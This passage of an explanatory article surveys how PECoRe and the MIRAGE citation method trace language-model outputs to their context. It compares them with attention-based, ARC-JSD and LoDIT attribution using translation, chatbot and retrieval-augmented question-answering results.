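Mohammed and Niculae recommend reporting attribution to the cues separately from pronoun accuracy. They say their method differs from PECoRe because it uses linguistic rules to specify the cues, for example by running software that finds the noun a pronoun refers to. Such rules make it easy to compare models on a known problem across large datasets, but they would not have revealed that *vous* depended on earlier formality.

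A more recent comparison, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026), ranked the attribution methods differently. It took attribution scores from existing translation models and fed them into the attention mechanism of a new model trained from scratch. The premise was that better scores should help the new model more. Of the eight methods tried on Marian-MT, the family that includes OpusMT, attention was among the three that helped most. Saliency, which uses only the length of the gradient and is the method most like PECoRe's scoring, gave smaller and less consistent gains. Attention did less well when the scores came from mBART, and for German–English it made the translations worse in three of the four ways of adding the scores.

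The two rankings measure different things. Nourbakhsh and colleagues translated sentences without any preceding context, so scores do well in their test if they show which source word matches which translated word. They also calculated the scores from the finished translation and gave them to the new model during testing, so the model had information about the answer. For French–English, gains reached 28.8 BLEU points with scores from Marian-MT and 35.9 with scores from mBART, but they treat these figures only as a way to compare methods. They also found that the scores a transformer could reproduce most easily helped most. This favours attention scores, because the test inserts the scores into attention.

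## Using PECoRe on unannotated translations, chatbot answers and citations

Most text has no human annotations, so Sarti and colleagues also ran both steps on ordinary translations and inspected the resulting pairs. The text came from Flores-101, a translation benchmark with groups of three to five consecutive sentences from English Wikipedia. They used KL divergence as both the CTI metric and the attribution target, and set the thresholds two standard deviations above the mean.

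### Errors in ordinary translations

In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. OpusMT Large correctly translated "they" as *ils* without the context but used the feminine *elles* with it. PECoRe traced *elles* to the market women, so the model had apparently linked "they" to them. Cue scores show how strongly a word affected the output, but not in which direction. Changing "women" to "men" and translating the passage again would be a firmer test.

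In another passage, mBART-50 translated the score in South Africa's "26-00 win" over Zambia as "26:00". The cues were the "10:00" start time in the previous sentence and its French translation. Without the context, the model wrote just "26". A test based on a list of known grammatical problems would not have covered this error, or the curved apostrophe that mBART-50 copied from its earlier French in the repository example.

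Some errors came from mistakes in the earlier translated text. mBART-50 mistranslated "reindeer husbandry" as *élevage de renards*, or fox farming, and wrote *renards* again in the next sentence. When it translated the second sentence alone, it correctly chose *rennes*. The French context is the model's own output, so one mistake can spread through a document. In a 2026 summary of the thesis, Sarti lists occasional overreliance on earlier translated text among the "critical weaknesses" that PECoRe exposed, along with gender errors caused by linking a pronoun to the wrong noun.

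Context also improved some translations. The model translated "WiFi door bell" using *porte* ("door") without context, but using *sonnette* ("doorbell") after a sentence that mentioned a doorbell. In another example, an earlier *biens* ("goods", masculine) led the model to choose *biens* over the feminine *marchandises*. The participle "taxed" then changed from *taxées* to *taxés* to agree with *biens*. CTI did not select the participle, as expected, because the fixed prefix already contained *biens*.

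Sarti and colleagues present 18 examples from Flores-101 and label six of them incorrect. They chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of context use, so six out of 18 is not an estimate of the models' error rate. No one marked all the context-dependent words in these passages, so the number that PECoRe missed is unknown.

### Chatbot answers

The same procedure works for a chatbot if the context is a system instruction or a document in the prompt. Sarti and colleagues tested it on three invented examples with Zephyr 7B, a chatbot model from 2023. In one, a customer wants to return something bought two months ago, but the shop's policy allows returns only within 30 days. The model refused the refund, and PECoRe traced the refusal to the 30-day limit.

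In another example, the context describes a fictional church in Groningen built in 1877, and the user asks how old it is. Zephyr replied that it was "143 years old (built in 1877)". The model relied on the right date but gave the wrong age, so a correct cue does not guarantee a correct answer. The pairs also do not show how the model arrived at 143. PECoRe linked the "1877" in brackets to the date in the context, but it linked "143" to the instruction to keep the answer short.

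Low reliance on the context can also be informative. In a 2024 demonstration of Inseq, Sarti and colleagues gave a model with 1.6 billion parameters several Wikipedia passages and a question about Hawaii. PECoRe found cues for the passage numbers that the model cited and for an extra remark about population, but the context had little influence on the answer itself, which suggested that the model had memorised it. The model still answered correctly when they asked the question without the passages.

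The second test shows that the model could answer from memory, so memory was probably the source in the first run too. Any user can run this test without access to the model's internals.

### How MIRAGE produces citations

Many chatbots answer from documents that a search system has added to the prompt, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The simplest way to get citations is to ask the model to write them. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with this method, Zephyr 7B left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 7B left 62.4%.

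Another option is an entailment model, a separate model that judges whether a document supports a sentence. But a document can support a sentence that the chatbot wrote from memory. Qi and colleagues wanted citations to the documents that the chatbot had used. MIRAGE, their adaptation of PECoRe, works as follows:

1. CTI selects the context-sensitive tokens in the answer by KL divergence, with all the documents together as the context.
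2. CCI scores the document tokens by their influence on the choice between the token that the model wrote and the one it would have written without the documents.
3. A filter keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, either the top three or the top 5%.
4. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain those tokens. A sentence receives all the citations of its context-sensitive tokens.

The CTI threshold is either calibrated or set per example. The calibrated threshold is the value that gives the best agreement with a set of human annotations. The per-example threshold needs no annotations and is one standard deviation above the mean, as in the PECoRe tests. Both filters in step 3 always keep at least one document token, so a sentence normally goes uncited only if CTI selects nothing in it.

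### Agreement with human judgements

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A small multilingual model had answered the questions from retrieved documents, and people had judged whether each document supported the answer.

MIRAGE needs to analyse the model as it writes the answer that people judged, but the dataset did not preserve the order of the documents. Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times per question until the model reproduced its original answer. This left 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples, plus 142 for calibration. They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that works best in English:

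| Method | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| TRUE on the original languages | 68.0% |
| TRUE after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, per-example threshold, top 3 | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, per-example threshold, top 5% | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 3 | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 5% | 86.7% |

Without translation, TRUE agreed with people on only 33.8% of the Bengali examples. MIRAGE's agreement with people varied less between the five languages because it used the internals of a model that already worked in all of them.

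Qi and colleagues also ran a version of MIRAGE on all 4,720 examples, forcing the model to score the original answer with one document at a time. The results agreed with human judgements 86.9% of the time with calibration and 82.7% without. Entailment models trained for this task reached 92.2%, and Google's PaLM 2 reached 94.1% after training on 250 examples. MIRAGE's advantage over these models is that it needs no separate judge.

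The annotators judged whether a document *supported* the answer, not whether the model *used* it. A correct decision can therefore count as an error, as in the translation tests. For example, if the model answers from memory, MIRAGE is right to give no citation, but is marked wrong if one of the documents contains the answer.

### Longer answers

For longer answers, Qi and colleagues used ELI5, a collection of "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum, with five web documents per question. Zephyr and LLaMA 2 generated answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues then removed those citations and had MIRAGE add new ones to the same text, so that they could compare the two sets of citations on identical answers.

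This dataset has no human judgements of citations, so TRUE served as the judge. Recall measures whether the cited documents together support a sentence, and precision measures whether each citation is needed. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
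| LLaMA 2 7B | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

For Zephyr, MIRAGE nearly doubled recall and slightly improved precision. For LLaMA 2, recall rose by about nine points but precision fell by nearly twelve. With the top-3 filter, the F1 was 25.1, slightly below that of LLaMA 2's own citations. Part of the improvement probably comes from adding citations to sentences that had none, since both models had left most sentences uncited and an uncited sentence scores zero.

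When Qi and colleagues stopped asking Zephyr for citations, its answers became somewhat more accurate and fluent, but MIRAGE's F1 fell from 45.6 to 34.1. They suspect the model relies less on the documents when it isn't asked to cite them.

An automatic judge can also penalise a correct decision. In one Zephyr answer, entering a code on a keypad can *prevent* false alarms, but according to the document, the code only *stops* the siren once it has gone off. TRUE classified the document as support and Zephyr's answer cited it, but MIRAGE produced no citation. In another run, Zephyr's answer was that a password could *cancel* the alarm, and MIRAGE did cite the document.

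MIRAGE made a different kind of mistake in an answer about overbooked flights, which began "According to a report from Science ABC". It cited both of the retrieved documents that had that website's name in their titles, although only one contained the facts in the sentence. The other document may well have made the name more likely, so the citation could correctly reflect its influence, but it doesn't help a reader check the facts.

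Qi and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none trained specifically to cite sources. They warn that the attribution method can significantly affect how faithful the citations are. MIRAGE requires access to the model's probabilities and gradients, which companies generally don't provide for their proprietary models.

### Testing whether the cited passage mattered

*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares the CCI step with its own method, which finds the document tokens that receive the most attention from each answer token. An extended version uses software to analyse the sentence's grammar and adds the evidence for grammatically related words. For "one" in "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", it also uses the evidence for "company", "earned" and "2012".

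They ran two tests. The first measured how often each method chose the passage that people had labelled as evidence for part of an answer. In the second, they removed the chosen passage and measured how far the log probability of the model's own words fell. A large fall means that the passage influenced the model, so this test is closer to faithfulness. With Qwen2 7B on QuoteSum, one of two datasets, the results were:

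| Method | Chose the human-labelled passage | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| CCI | 71.3% | 5.70 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 |
| Random passage | not reported | 0.81 |
| Most influential passage, found by trying each one | not reported | 6.41 |

Plain attention matched the human labels better than CCI did, but the passages it chose had less influence on the model. CCI was 22 points behind the extended method at matching the labels, but fairly close to it at finding influential passages. Ranking the methods by human labels alone would have greatly understated how well CCI found those passages.

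The two tests used different text, which could partly explain why their results differ. The human-labelled answers came with the datasets, so CCI was applied to words that the model had not generated. The removal test used the model's own answers and the tokens that CTI had selected.

Ding and colleagues also used Llama 2 to find the passages behind Qwen2's answers. The fall in log probability was 5.43 for CCI and 6.18 for attention with grammar, almost the same as when Qwen2 itself was used. Both models probably needed the same passage to answer the question. Running an open model on the same text can therefore identify likely sources for a proprietary model's answer. The similar results also mean that doing well on the removal test is weak evidence that a method has captured how a particular model works.

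The removal test supports a more modest conclusion than the claim in Sarti's 2026 summary that MIRAGE ensures faithfulness to the model's inner workings. CCI usually finds an influential passage, but so does a method that examines the wrong model.

CCI produced poor citations for newer models. On ELI5, Qwen2's own citations had an F1 of 30.6, compared with 24.7 for CCI and 33.6 for plain attention. On ASQA, another set of questions with long answers, the F1 scores were 55.3, 42.9 and 56.1. Ding and colleagues applied CCI to whole sentences, which appears to leave out MIRAGE's first step. Tracing every word to its top three cues would add unnecessary citations, and CCI's precision on ELI5 was only 18.9.

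CCI was also slow. On QuoteSum, it took 2.9 seconds for each part of an answer, compared with 0.05 seconds for attention with grammar. On ASQA, it took almost 22 seconds and needed three graphics cards.

### Removing one sentence at a time

MIRAGE removes all the documents together and uses gradients to divide the effect among them. ARC-JSD, a method introduced by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Attributing Response to Context*, takes a more direct approach. It removes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the answer's probabilities, keeping the answer fixed as PECoRe does. It measures the change at each token with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but is symmetric and has a maximum value, then adds up the changes over the whole answer.

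They tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering datasets that label the sentences containing the evidence. It chose a labelled sentence more often than the other methods, with an average improvement of about 10.7%. That average covers all the methods compared, including MIRAGE, so it doesn't show how much ARC-JSD improved on MIRAGE specifically. The main tests used models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In a further comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B, ARC-JSD still had the best balance of accuracy and computation.

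Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE needs slightly more than four times as much computation as ARC-JSD. In their formula, MIRAGE's computation grows with the square of the number of context sentences. However, MIRAGE computes gradients once for each selected answer token, so its computation should depend on the length of the answer. ARC-JSD must run the model once for every context sentence, about 94 times for an average example in their longest dataset. MIRAGE could therefore need less computation than ARC-JSD for a short answer from a long document.

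ARC-JSD also avoids a problem with relative thresholds, which can select a token that the context hardly affected. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. But ARC-JSD removes one sentence at a time, so if two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change very little, and both can get low scores even though the model relied on that fact.

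In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) criticise MIRAGE for requiring extra runs of the model. They also consider its comparison of the answer with and without the whole context inaccurate for long contexts. Their method, LoDIT, gives each document a label such as "AA" and fine-tunes the model. As the model writes each answer token, LoDIT uses the scores the model assigns to the labels to choose citations.

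This adds little delay, and Albarede and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on several measures. However, LoDIT assumes that a high score for a label means the model used the document, based on evidence that such scores indicate *relevance*. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so LoDIT can't explain an answer the original model already gave.

### Models that cite or reason

Newer models can write citations more reliably, but those citations may still not show which document the model used. In 2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation to a factual answer. It used activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run of a model with values from another and measures the effect on the output. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the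 document. MIRAGE can also cite a document because of a shared name, as in the "Science ABC" error, although there the name influenced the answer as well as the citation.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes PECoRe's fixed prefix a bigger problem. Suppose a model copies "1877" from a document into its reasoning and calculates an age several lines later. When CTI reaches the age, the date is already in the prefix, so removing the document may barely change the prediction. CTI could select the copied date but miss the age, which is the answer the user wants. Tracing the age to the document would then require first tracing it to the date in the reasoning.

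Other researchers have begun to study attribution through reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does so for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. To compare attribution methods, the researchers keep the model's reasoning and answer fixed, then remove or restore parts of the input in order of the scores each method gives them. A good method should identify the parts whose removal makes that reasoning and answer much less likely. The test measures influence on the reasoning and answer together, so a method could do well mainly by finding parts that influence the reasoning.
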